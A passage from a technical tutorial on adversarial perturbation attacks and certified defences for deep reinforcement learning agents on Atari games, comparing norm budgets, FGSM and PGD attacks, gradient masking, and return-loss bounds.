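Under ℓ1, the attacker can change the pixels by a total of at most εd. One unit of change to pixel i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker pushes the pixel with the largest |gᵢ| to black or white, then moves on to the next largest until the total reaches εd.

The factors √d and d come from the ℓ∞ step. A vector whose d components are all +ε or −ε has ℓ2 norm ε√d and ℓ1 norm εd, so the scaled ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are just large enough to include it.

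Four mid-grey pixels with g = (4, 2, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1 show the difference:

| Norm | Budget | Best perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 per pixel | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.80 |
| ℓ2 | length 0.2 | (0.17, 0.09, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.94 |
| ℓ1 | total 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.60 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) gives one formula for every norm, ε·g/‖g‖ₚ, and Korkmaz's 2024 survey repeats it. The formula is right for ℓ2 but gives a weaker step under the other two norms. In the example, its ℓ∞ step is (0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025), which raises the loss by only 0.55.

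### A budget of 0.001 on a frame stack

For a frame stack, d = 28,224 and √d is exactly 168. A budget of ε = 0.001 then allows:

- a change of 0.001 to every pixel under ℓ∞;
- a perturbation of length 0.168 under ℓ2, enough to change a single pixel by a sixth of the range if all the others stay the same;
- a total change of 28.2 under ℓ1, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white, or seven in each frame.

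Pixels that start out grey cost less to whiten, so the ℓ1 attacker can often change more than 28.

The ℓ∞ perturbation makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker, and at this size nobody could see the change. In Huang and colleagues' Pong example, it made the DQN agent miss the ball. In a second example, under ℓ1, the perturbation drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent again lost the point. The attack ranks pixels by the size of their gradient, without any reference to balls, and the top-ranked pixels lay where a ball would have changed the agent's choice.

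In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained PPO agents on Pong and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the result back inside the budget after each one. Some agents had an ordinary network, and others had a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Successful ℓ2 attacks made the opponent's paddle look shifted and obscured the exact position of the puck. They also altered the white walls at the edge of the court, perhaps, the researchers suggest, because a straight wall resembles a paddle after the convolutional layers. The researchers saw no clear structure in the ℓ∞ perturbations.

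### Whether equal ε is a fair comparison

Huang and colleagues found that, at the same ε, ℓ1 attacks lowered the agents' returns the most. Most of this result follows from how they scaled the budgets. Every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and every perturbation within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore use any perturbation available to the other two, as well as some that are not. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, the ℓ1 step would raise it at least as much as the other steps for any network.

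The attacker's linear approximation evidently remained useful in the experiment even when a pixel turned from black to white. It could have failed, because real networks are nonlinear and such a change moves the observation far from the point where the attacker computed the gradient.

The size of the gap between norms is more informative than the ranking. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) scale their budgets the same way, as ε∞·d^(1/p). They point out that the loss then rises by a similar amount under every norm if the gradient's components are all similar in size. A large gap is therefore a sign that a few pixels carry much of the gradient. For comparison, if the components followed a normal distribution, the ℓ2 step on a frame stack would raise the loss 1.25 times as much as the ℓ∞ step. The ℓ1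 step at ε = 0.001 would raise it about 4.5 times as much, assuming the most influential pixels all had room for a full change.

Barbara and colleagues measured the smallest attack that brought an agent's average Pong score below zero, which allows a rough check. Their figures only make sense on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, because one of them is random noise of size 18.7. The ordinary network lost at 0.38 under ℓ∞ and at a length of 19.5 under ℓ2. Dividing 19.5 by 168 (for the usual stack) gives 0.116, so the ℓ2 attack succeeded at an ε about 3.3 times smaller. This ratio is not a clean measurement, because PGD takes more than one step and the attacks had to make the agent lose games, not just raise a loss. But it is well above 1.25, which suggests that the gradient was concentrated on a small part of the frame, with the paddle and puck the obvious candidates.

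Simon-Gabriel and colleagues justify the scaling on the grounds that, on average, it preserves the ratio between the length of the image and the length of the perturbation, which might correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. They add that finding a norm that matches perception is a separate project. Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack is far from this average. Turning 28 pixels from black to white gives a perturbation of length 5.3, which is 32 times the length of the haze at the same ε. If the lengths were made equal instead, ℓ2 would be the strongest attack in the linear approximation, because the step along the gradient is the best step of a given length. A different way of matching budgets could therefore reverse the finding that ℓ1 does the most damage.

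*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested how much ℓ1 attacks on image classifiers depend on large changes to single pixels, by keeping the total budget and capping the change to each number in the image. In all 18 combinations of dataset, network and attack, some cap of 32/255 or lower kept at least 95% of the attack's success, with a median of 97%. Against one network trained on ImageNet photographs, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%. These results required enforcing the cap during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation worked much worse, by up to 88 percentage points.

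If each pixel could change by at most 32/255, an attack would have to change at least 225 pixels to use the full ℓ1 budget of 28.2 on a frame stack, and it could no longer draw a bright ball on a dark background. Results on photographs are a poor guide to whether the attack would still beat a Pong agent, because the evidence for a photograph's label is spread over much of the image, while much of what matters in Pong is in a few pixels.

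### The 8-bit limit

Atari frames normally store brightness in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.001 is therefore about a quarter of a grey level, and it disappears when software rounds the pixel back to a whole number. The same happens to any change below half a level. A change between half a level and a full one gets rounded up to a full one, so 1/255 is the smallest uniform change that can survive storage. (Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding would behave differently, since every slightly darkened pixel would end up a full level darker.)

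Huang and colleagues report that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases, and that the perturbed frames are indistinguishable from the originals in 8-bit form. This is strong evidence that the change is imperceptible, but it also means that no 8-bit image file or screen could reproduce it. The perturbation exists only in the floating-point numbers that the network receives, so the attacker has to alter them after preprocessing. Rounding the input to whole grey levels just before it reaches the network would remove this particular attack with almost no extra computation.

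Rounding pixel values doesn't help much against an attacker who uses a slightly larger budget. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 1/255, which is one intensity level in an 8-bit frame, and an undefended DQN agent still lost every point of Pong.

Rounding affects the other norms less. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ2 budget can change 1,835 of the 28,224 pixel values by a full grey level, and the ℓ1 budget can change 7,197. Rounding removes the ℓ∞ perturbation entirely at this ε, but the false ball would look much the same. Comparisons between norms at very small ε therefore also depend on whether the experimenters stored the perturbed frames in 8 bits.

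### The main budgets in grey levels

Papers state their budgets on different scales and under different norms, which makes them easy to misread. For instance, *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) shows Pong frames with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.4. Its ℓ2 formula has no factor of √d, so 2.4 is the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation. Spread evenly over a full stack of frames, that is 0.014 per input value. Over a single 80×80 frame it would be exactly 0.03, matching the ℓ∞ budget, which may explain the choice of 2.4.

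| Source | Budget as stated | Grey levels per pixel | Survives rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.001 | 0.26 | no |
| Kos and Song | ℓ∞, 0.001 | 0.26 | no |
| Kos and Song | ℓ∞, 0.005 and 0.01 | 1.3 and 2.6 | yes |
| Barbara and colleagues, ordinary network (smallest winning attack) | ℓ∞, 0.38 of 255 | 0.38 | no |
| Barbara and colleagues, most robust network (smallest winning attack) | ℓ∞, 2.08 of 255 | 2.1 | yes |
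| Zhang and colleagues | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 1 | yes |
| Fischer and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.004 | 1.02 | yes |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 7.7 | yes |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | ℓ2, length 2.4 | 3.6 if spread evenly over a stack | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 of 255 | 24 | yes |

The largest budget in the table is about 94 times the smallest. For scale, random noise of up to 5 grey levels did little harm to the Pong agent in Kos and Song's comparison, but noise of 13 grey levels severely degraded its play. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is 64 grey levels.

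Two attacks with the same norm and budget can differ in strength because the size of the input also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues argue from a linear model that the effect of an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this to the square root, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, and they found in experiments on classifiers that this dependence persisted after training. Kos and Song's 42×42 frames have 1,764 inputs, a sixteenth as many as a full stack of four 84×84 frames. If the square-root rule carries over to policies, a budget of 0.001 on one of these smaller frames moves the output about a quarter as far as it would on the full stack.

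### When a few pixels are the ball

The usual justification for a small budget is that it leaves the observation essentially unchanged. Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to a set of neighbouring states, chosen so that the observation is "still meaningful (yet not accurate)". A small norm more or less guarantees this for a photograph of a dog, since altering 28 pixels doesn't turn the dog into a cat. It doesn't give the same guarantee in Pong, because the ball is so small.

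Suppose the ball covers two pixels in each processed frame and the background is black. To move the ball, the attacker erases two pixels and draws two new ones in each of four frames, 16 changes in all. This perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 16, well within the budget of 28.2 at ε = 0.001. Its ℓ2 norm is 4, about 24 times the budget of 0.168, and its ℓ∞ norm is 1, a thousand times the budget of 0.001.

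The ℓ1 attacker can thus show the agent a normal frame of Pong with the ball in the wrong place. An agent that moves its paddle to meet that ball is responding correctly to the frame, and a person would be misled in the same way. The false ball in Huang and colleagues' example is a milder case because the real ball is still there, but part of the harm may again come from false information about the game. Their ℓ1 results therefore mix the network's sensitivity to meaningless changes with its proper response to misleading ones, and we can't separate the two effects from the return alone. Large ℓ2 budgets have the same problem. If the ball is brighter than the background by only half the range, moving it takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2, which is within the 2.4 that Inkawhich and colleagues used.

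An ℓ∞ budget of one or two grey levels largely avoids the difficulty because it is too small to draw a clearly visible ball or erase one. When an agent loses at that budget, the network is at fault, so the ℓ∞ results are better evidence of fragility than the ℓ1 results, even though ℓ1 attacks do more damage at the same ε. The exception would be a game in which an object differs from its background by only one or two grey levels after conversion to greyscale.

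Norms can also assign a large size to harmless changes. Brightening every pixel by 0.05, or 13 grey levels, leaves the game just as easy for a person to follow. Yet this change has an ℓ2 norm of 8.4 and an ℓ1 norm of 1,411, both larger than those for moving the ball. Korkmaz's survey treats such changes, including shifts, blurring and altered brightness or contrast, as a separate test of an agent. It cites work in which agents trained to withstand small-norm perturbations coped worse with these visible changes than agents with standard training did. It also reports that the directions to which policies are most sensitive are uncorrelated with how similar the frames look.

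Korkmaz's 2021 paper sets the budget by the agent's behaviour instead of by visibility. The limit, κ, is an ℓ2 length at which a perturbation in a random direction has no significant effect on the return. If an attack of length κ ruins the return, its direction must be the cause. Direction can make a very large difference. In Barbara and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary network lost to random noise only at a size of 18.7 grey levels. If each pixel's noise was drawn uniformly from −18.7 to 18.7, its ℓ2 length over a stack of frames is about 1,800, some 93 times the length of the ℓ2 attack that beat the same network.

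However, this rule doesn't ensure that a perturbation preserves the meaning of the frame. Random noise almost never forms a ball, so an agent can be unaffected by noise of a given norm and still respond correctly to a perturbation of the same norm that adds a ball in the wrong place.

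## One gradient step or many

FGSM uses the whole budget in one step. If the loss bends within the budget, the direction of that step may be wrong for part of the way, so PGD recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps. With an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and K steps, the attacker does the following for each observation x:

1. Choose a starting point, either x itself or x plus random noise of up to ε per pixel.
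2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current point x′.
3. Move to x′ + α·sign(∇J(x′)).
4. Project: return any pixel that is now more than ε from its true value to the nearest allowed value, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps, then hand the result to the policy.

With K = 1, α = ε and no random start, this procedure is FGSM. An attacker with more time can run the procedure from several random starting points and keep the best result. *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism* (2021) does this for adversarial examples in general.

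Fischer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both set α = ε/K. The steps then add up to at most ε, so projecting onto the budget never changes the result. However, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the gradient pushes a pixel the right way in seven of ten steps and the wrong way in the other three, the pixel ends up only 0.4ε from its true value. With α = ε/4, it would have reached the edge. Zhang and colleagues' attack on DQN agents also starts at the true observation, with no random noise, so it is a fairly mild form of PGD.

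### When one step is enough

If no component of the gradient changes sign along the way, K steps of size ε/K lead to exactly the same perturbation as FGSM. Whether signs change depends largely on the budget. A second-order approximation of the loss is

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + ηᵀg + ½ηᵀHη

where g is the gradient at x and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. Halving the perturbation halves the linear term but quarters the curvature term, so at a small enough budget one step does almost as well as many.

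Fischer and colleagues' results suggest that a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level, is small enough for undefended DQN agents. Each score is an average over 15 games:

| Game | No attack | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 7.4 | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
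| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One gradient step removes most of the policy's score in every game. In Boxing, 50 steps did slightly less harm than four steps, which can happen because the attack loss is only a proxy for the return.

The number of steps mattered more for another set of DQN agents in the same experiment. During training, an attacker tried to sabotage these agents by perturbing their frames with a single gradient step towards the action they already preferred. In Pong, such an agent scored 20.5 without a test-time attack, −5.8 under one step, −12.9 under four and −13.7 under 50. In Bank Heist, it kept 63% of its score under one step but only 21% under four. The Bank Heist scores vary widely from game to game, but the gap in Pong is too large to be chance. Perhaps training on one-step perturbations made these networks less sensitive to that kind specifically, though Fischer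 and colleagues don't test this.

A made-up loss with one input shows how curvature can defeat a single step. Let the margin be

M(η) = −0.2 + 10η − 90η²

so that the agent changes its action when M is positive. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves the input by the full 0.1, where M = −0.1, and the attack fails. Ten steps of 0.01 climb to 0.05 and then alternate between 0.05 and 0.06, where M is about 0.075, and the attack succeeds. FGSM would also have succeeded with any budget between about 0.026 and 0.085. This gives a useful test of an attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so if the agent plays better as ε grows, the attacker is probably overshooting.

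### Flat and masked gradients

More steps don't help if the gradient is zero at the starting point. This happens, for example, when a DQN agent's Q-values are so widely spaced that the softmax saturates. The remedy is to use a different loss, such as the margin, or to start from a different point.

Gradient masking is the more general problem, in which the network's gradient is of little use to the attacker even though damaging perturbations exist within the budget. Rounding each pixel to a whole grey level before it reaches the network stops perturbations of 0.001, and it also masks the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and applying it only when checking the result.

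The attacker's own models can also have bad gradients. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using gradients from a critic they had trained for the purpose. An attack through an ordinary critic reduced the policy's return from 3,168 to 2,757, which looks like decent robustness. When they trained the critic with an extra penalty to limit how much small changes in the action could change its output, the attack reduced the same policy's return to 779.

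An evaluator should suspect gradient masking if random noise does more harm than the gradient attack, or if perturbations computed on a different network do more harm than those computed on the agent's own. Neither should happen if the white-box attack finds nearly the worst perturbation, because the attacker could also have used the noise or the other network's perturbations.

### Momentum and minimum-norm attacks

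Plain PGD can bounce back and forth when the gradient keeps changing direction. Momentum smooths the path by keeping a running sum v of past gradients:

v ← μv + g/‖g‖₁ and x′ ← x′ + α·sign(v)

where μ sets how much the older gradients count. In the Nesterov version, the attacker computes g a little further ahead, at x′ + μv. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Korkmaz with introducing this version for reinforcement learning policies in 2020. Momentum changes how the attacker searches the budget but not what the budget allows. Against an undefended agent that already scores −21 on Pong after one step, it has nothing left to gain.

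Minimum-norm attacks have a different aim. Instead of fixing a budget and looking for the most damaging perturbation, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. The best-known version comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 work on image classifiers. For a DQN agent, it can take the form

minimise ‖η‖₂² + c·max(−M(x + η), 0)

where M is the margin. The second term disappears once the agent changes its action, and the constant c sets how much that counts against keeping η short. The attacker usually tries several values of c, takes many gradient steps for each, and keeps the shortest perturbation that works.

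*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) applies the method to policies, with any action except the agent's best one as the target. Korkmaz uses it to find the distance to the nearest boundary beyond which the agent takes a non-optimal action. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) describes a variant that adds a penalty on the total change, ‖η‖₁, to make the perturbations sparser. Korkmaz reports that the sparser perturbations have a similar ℓ2 length to the originals.

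For the earlier made-up agent with two inputs and three actions, a, b and c, the shortest perturbation that switches its action from a to b is (0.02, 0.04), with a length of 0.045. Reaching c, the worst action, takes a length of 0.2, so a minimum-norm attacker without a target always ends up at b. An attacker that instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs would choose (0, 0.05), which is slightly longer but alters only one input.

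Such an attack gives a distance for each frame, which is useful because it doesn't depend on a choice of ε. This distance is only an upper bound on the true one, since the search may have missed a shorter perturbation. Like the margin attack, it also doesn't account for how bad the new action is. An agent with many near-ties between equally good actions would appear fragile by this measure but might lose very little of its return.

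### Four Atari games at one grey level

Zhang and colleagues tested undefended and defended DQN agents on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They trained each agent for 6 million frames without a frame stack, so the attacker perturbed only the current frame. They attacked the agents with ten-step PGD on the top-action loss, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, and averaged each score over 50 episodes.

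The vanilla agent fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist. The defended agents fared very differently from one another:

| Defended agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, half of frames attacked | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| Fischer and colleagues (four-step attack) | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 | 12,107 → 5,753 |
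| Margin penalty, PGD search | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
| Margin penalty, convex relaxation | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |

The adversarially trained agent in the first row follows a method that Behzadan and Munir published in late 2017. When it wasn't attacked, it played worse than the vanilla agent, and the training gave it no protection against attack. The method did better in Behzadan and Munir's own test, with a Pong score of −5 under attack instead of −21. The agents and training runs were different, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. Still, the −5 suggested partial robustness, and none remained under ten-step PGD. Kos and Song also retrained a Pong agent on perturbations from FGSM, an attack that Zhang and colleagues consider too weak to be a serious test.

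Fischer and colleagues avoided the instability of adversarial training by using two networks. One learns Q-values from clean frames in the usual way, and the other, a "student" network, learns to choose the same actions on perturbed frames. Zhang and colleagues took the figures in that row from the earlier paper, where the agents had less training and faced a weaker attack, so the row isn't directly comparable with the others.

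The last two agents have the margin penalty described earlier, which requires the worst perturbation of each training frame. Finding that perturbation exactly is impractical for a network of this size. The PGD version searches for it with gradient steps and may miss it. The convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinearities with simpler constraints to compute an upper bound on the true maximum of the penalty, and training lowers that bound. Training with the relaxation takes about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for the vanilla agent.

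Zhang and colleagues also attacked the agent trained with the relaxation using 50 steps instead of ten. It scored 21.0, 30.0, 1,235 and 44,678 on the four games, so the extra steps did no more harm. This shows that ten steps were not too coarse, but both attacks could still miss a damaging perturbation elsewhere in the budget. They set the step size to ε/K and started from the true frame both times, so the 50-step attack follows roughly the same path as the ten-step one in smaller steps. Random restarts or a different attack loss would have been a better check.

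The agent trained with the PGD search needed that check more, because masking is most likely when an agent is tested with much the same kind of search it learned to resist. Its score of 21 on Pong may reflect real robustness, but a ten-step search from a fixed starting point can't establish that.

### Certified action rates

An attack can show that an agent is fragile but not that it is robust, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's action on a given frame. The certified action rate is the share of the agent's actions during play that have such a proof.

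The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. A unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the unit's value can change by at most ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. A ReLU activation sets negative values to zero, so it does the same to the ends of the interval. The next layer takes these intervals as its inputs, and so on to the output. The final result is an upper bound uᵢ on how far each alternative's Q-value could exceed that of the top action:

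Qᵢ(x′) − Q_a*(x′) ≤ uᵢ for every x′ within the budget

If uᵢ is below zero for every alternative, the attacker cannot change the agent's action, so there is no need to run an attack.

The bounds can be very loose. Suppose two units output the value of the same pixel, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range of −2ε to 2ε. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with a tighter relaxation that takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

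A frame without a certificate may still be safe. The agent trained with the PGD search had a certified action rate of 0% on all four games, including Pong, where the attack did no harm. The largest budget Fischer and colleagues could certify for their undefended Pong agent averaged 0.00000067, nearly 6,000 times smaller than one grey level. Attacks reported so far can ruin an undefended Pong agent with budgets of about half a grey level and below. The true safe limit lies somewhere between these two figures.

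The agent trained with the relaxation had certified action rates of 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. In the Pong and Freeway episodes tested, the certificates show that the attack can't change any action, so the game and its return stay the same as without an attack. The doubts about the 50-step test therefore don't matter for those episodes. On RoadRunner, more than half of the actions have no certificate, so the claim that the agent is robust still depends on PGD having been a strong enough attack.

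Even a few missing certificates prevent a guarantee about the return. If n decisions are uncertified and the attacker can choose between m actions at each, the episode can unfold in up to mⁿ ways. At BankHeist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would have 16 uncertified ones. Two possible actions at each would give up to 65,536 playthroughs. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a certificate applies to the frames the agent visited, and they couldn't check every possible start of the game.

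A high certified rate doesn't show that an agent plays well either, because an agent that ignored the screen and always pressed the same button would have a certified rate of 100%. The rate is informative only alongside the natural return, which is sometimes lower for defended agents. Zhang and colleagues' fully certified Freeway agent scored 30, four points below the vanilla agent. Fischer and colleagues' provably trained Pong agent scored 5.1, compared with 20.2 for the undefended one.

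### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

A 2023 study by Korkmaz, cited in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that agents with Zhang and colleagues' defence remained vulnerable to perturbations whose directions don't depend on the particular policy. This doesn't contradict the certificates on Pong, which cover only changes of up to one grey level per pixel. Any perturbation that makes a fully certified agent change its action must be larger than that.

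Li, Zhang and colleagues also attribute the fragility of vanilla agents to the training objective. Standard DQN training reduces the average error of the Q-values, but a network with a small average error can still be badly wrong in tiny regions close to ordinary frames, where an attacker searches. They argue that training should reduce the largest error instead, and they prove that, if a few exceptional states are excluded, the best policy without an attack is also the best one under attack. On this view, the points lost on Freeway result from a flaw in the training method, and a robust agent need not lose them.

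In practice, it has been hard to make a policy robust without lowering its natural return (the return it gets when not under attack), at least for continuous control. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard policy with one trained against a worst-case adversary on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The robust policy's natural return was 2,095, less than half of the standard policy's 4,662.

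Their results for the standard policy also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. With the same budget each time, the policy's return was 4,584 under a critic-based attack and 4,507 under the divergence-based MAD attack. An evaluator who ran only these two attacks would have reported a loss of about 3%. An attack using a specially trained critic, the kind that revealed the Hopper policy's weakness, reduced the return to 1,062. A learned adversary, which is a stronger test than any per-step gradient attack, reduced it to 336.

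Tests with stronger attacks can also overstate an agent's robustness, because learned adversaries have many settings to tune. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were often ineffective against another. An agent can therefore look robust because evaluators tuned their attackers on a different agent. In their own continuous-control tests, Andam et al. used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200.

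## How wrong actions add up to lost return

A perturbation changes the policy network's outputs. This may change the agent's action, and the new action may lower the return. Papers on attacks report measurements from each of these stages, but a large effect at one stage doesn't guarantee an effect at the next.

### Outputs, actions and return

The change in the network's output is the easiest to measure, for example as a KL divergence or a shift in Q-values. It can be large without changing what a greedy agent does, for example if every Q-value in a frame of Pong rises by 5. Some DQN agents use a "dueling" network, which adds one value for the state to a separate advantage for each action. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that only the advantages decide the action, so an attack that shifts only the state's value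 doesn't change what the agent does.

The share of actions changed is the fraction of time steps at which the agent acts differently from how it would have acted on the true observation. Some of these changes don't affect the score. An Atari joystick has nine positions and a button, which together make 18 actions. In a game that responds only to the vertical direction of the stick, these fall into three groups of six equivalent actions. An attack could replace every action with another from the same group, such as "up" with "up with the button", and change 100% of the agent's actions without changing its score.

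Oikarinen and colleagues allow for this in a defence called RADIAL. During training, they penalise possible switches between actions and weight each switch by the difference in Q-value, so a switch to an equally good action adds nothing to the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' margin penalty, described earlier, does not weight switches this way.

At the other extreme, a single changed action can end an episode. Suppose an agent earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and any wrong action ends the episode. If an attack changes each action with a probability of 1%, the agent lasts about 100 steps on average and loses 90% of its return, even though the attack changes only one action per episode.

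### The cost of each action

The return lost is a sum of costs, one for each action. Let V(s) be the discounted return the agent can expect from state s without an attack, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. The cost of taking a in s is

c(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

and the expected discounted return that an attack takes away, starting from s₀, is

loss = average of c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + …

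where the average runs over episodes under attack. To see why, note that Q(s_t, a_t) is on average the next reward plus γV(s_{t+1}). After this substitution, every V except V(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is V(s₀) minus the discounted rewards the agent actually earned.

A duplicate action loses no return, and an action that improves on the agent's usual choice has a negative loss. The states in the sum are the ones the agent visits under attack, which may be very different from those in normal play. A Pong agent that has drifted to the wrong end of its court may face decisions it never faces when it plays well. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the total loss by multiplying the number of changed actions by the average loss from a mistake in normal play.

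### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues add an attacker to the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. Their state-adversarial version adds B(s), the set of states the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. For an ℓ∞ attack on an Atari agent, B(s) contains every observation within ε of the true one.

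The adversary ν shows the agent ν(s) instead of s. For a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary, the value of a state under attack satisfies the Bellman equation

V_ν(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V_ν(s′)]

Only the policy receives the false state ν(s), while the transition and the reward depend on the true state s. Attacking the observation therefore has the same effect as replacing the agent's policy with a worse one.

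For the strongest adversary, the equation needs a minimum in front:

V_min(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V_min(s′)]

In a small problem, a computer can solve this by repetition. It sets every V_min to zero, evaluates the right-hand side for each state, and repeats the calculation with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with a discount of 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. Atari games have far too many states for this method.

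Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary looks only at the current state and always perturbs a given state in the same way, as FGSM does against a fixed network. They prove that, for a fixed policy, one such adversary minimises the value of every state at once, and randomising would not help the attacker.

### Three states and a coin

The example has three states arranged in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move". The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving in state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

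The best policy without an attack is to move in state 1 and stay in the other two, which is worth 100 from any starting point. If an adversary can show the agent any state, it can show state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent moves. Every action is then wrong, and the value falls to 0. A single mistake lowers the value by only 1 out of 100, because an undisturbed agent would earn the full reward again from the next step. The value reaches 0 because the attack causes a mistake at every step.

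An agent that ignores its observations and flips a coin earns 0.5 per step on average. That is worth 50 with or without the attack, because the adversary has nothing to influence:

| Policy | Value without attack (from states 1, 2, 3) | Value under attack (from states 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
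| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The other five deterministic policies also earn 0 under attack, because the adversary can trigger either action in any state. Zhang and colleagues use the example to prove that there may be no best policy under attack. To match "always stay" in states 2 and 3, an agent must never move in those states. But to earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes move when it sees state 1, and the adversary can then make it sometimes move in states 2 and 3 by showing it state 1 there.

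The agent can do better than the coin-flip policy by moving with a probability of 0.1 in every state. This policy has an expected return between 60 and 66, depending on the starting state, and is just as immune to the attack.

This adversary is far more powerful than one with a small perturbation budget because it can make any state look like any other. The example therefore shows how much return a policy can lose when it confuses states, but not how easily an attacker can cause that confusion. If the adversary could only make states 2 and 3 look alike, the best policy would lose no return, because it takes the same action in both. Only experiments can show whether a change of one grey level can make a network treat two very different Pong positions alike.

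### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action distributions at a true state and at any state the adversary may show in its place. (For discrete actions, this distance is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others.) Then in every state

V(s) − V_min(s) ≤ α·δ, with α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max

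where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. At a discount of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward.

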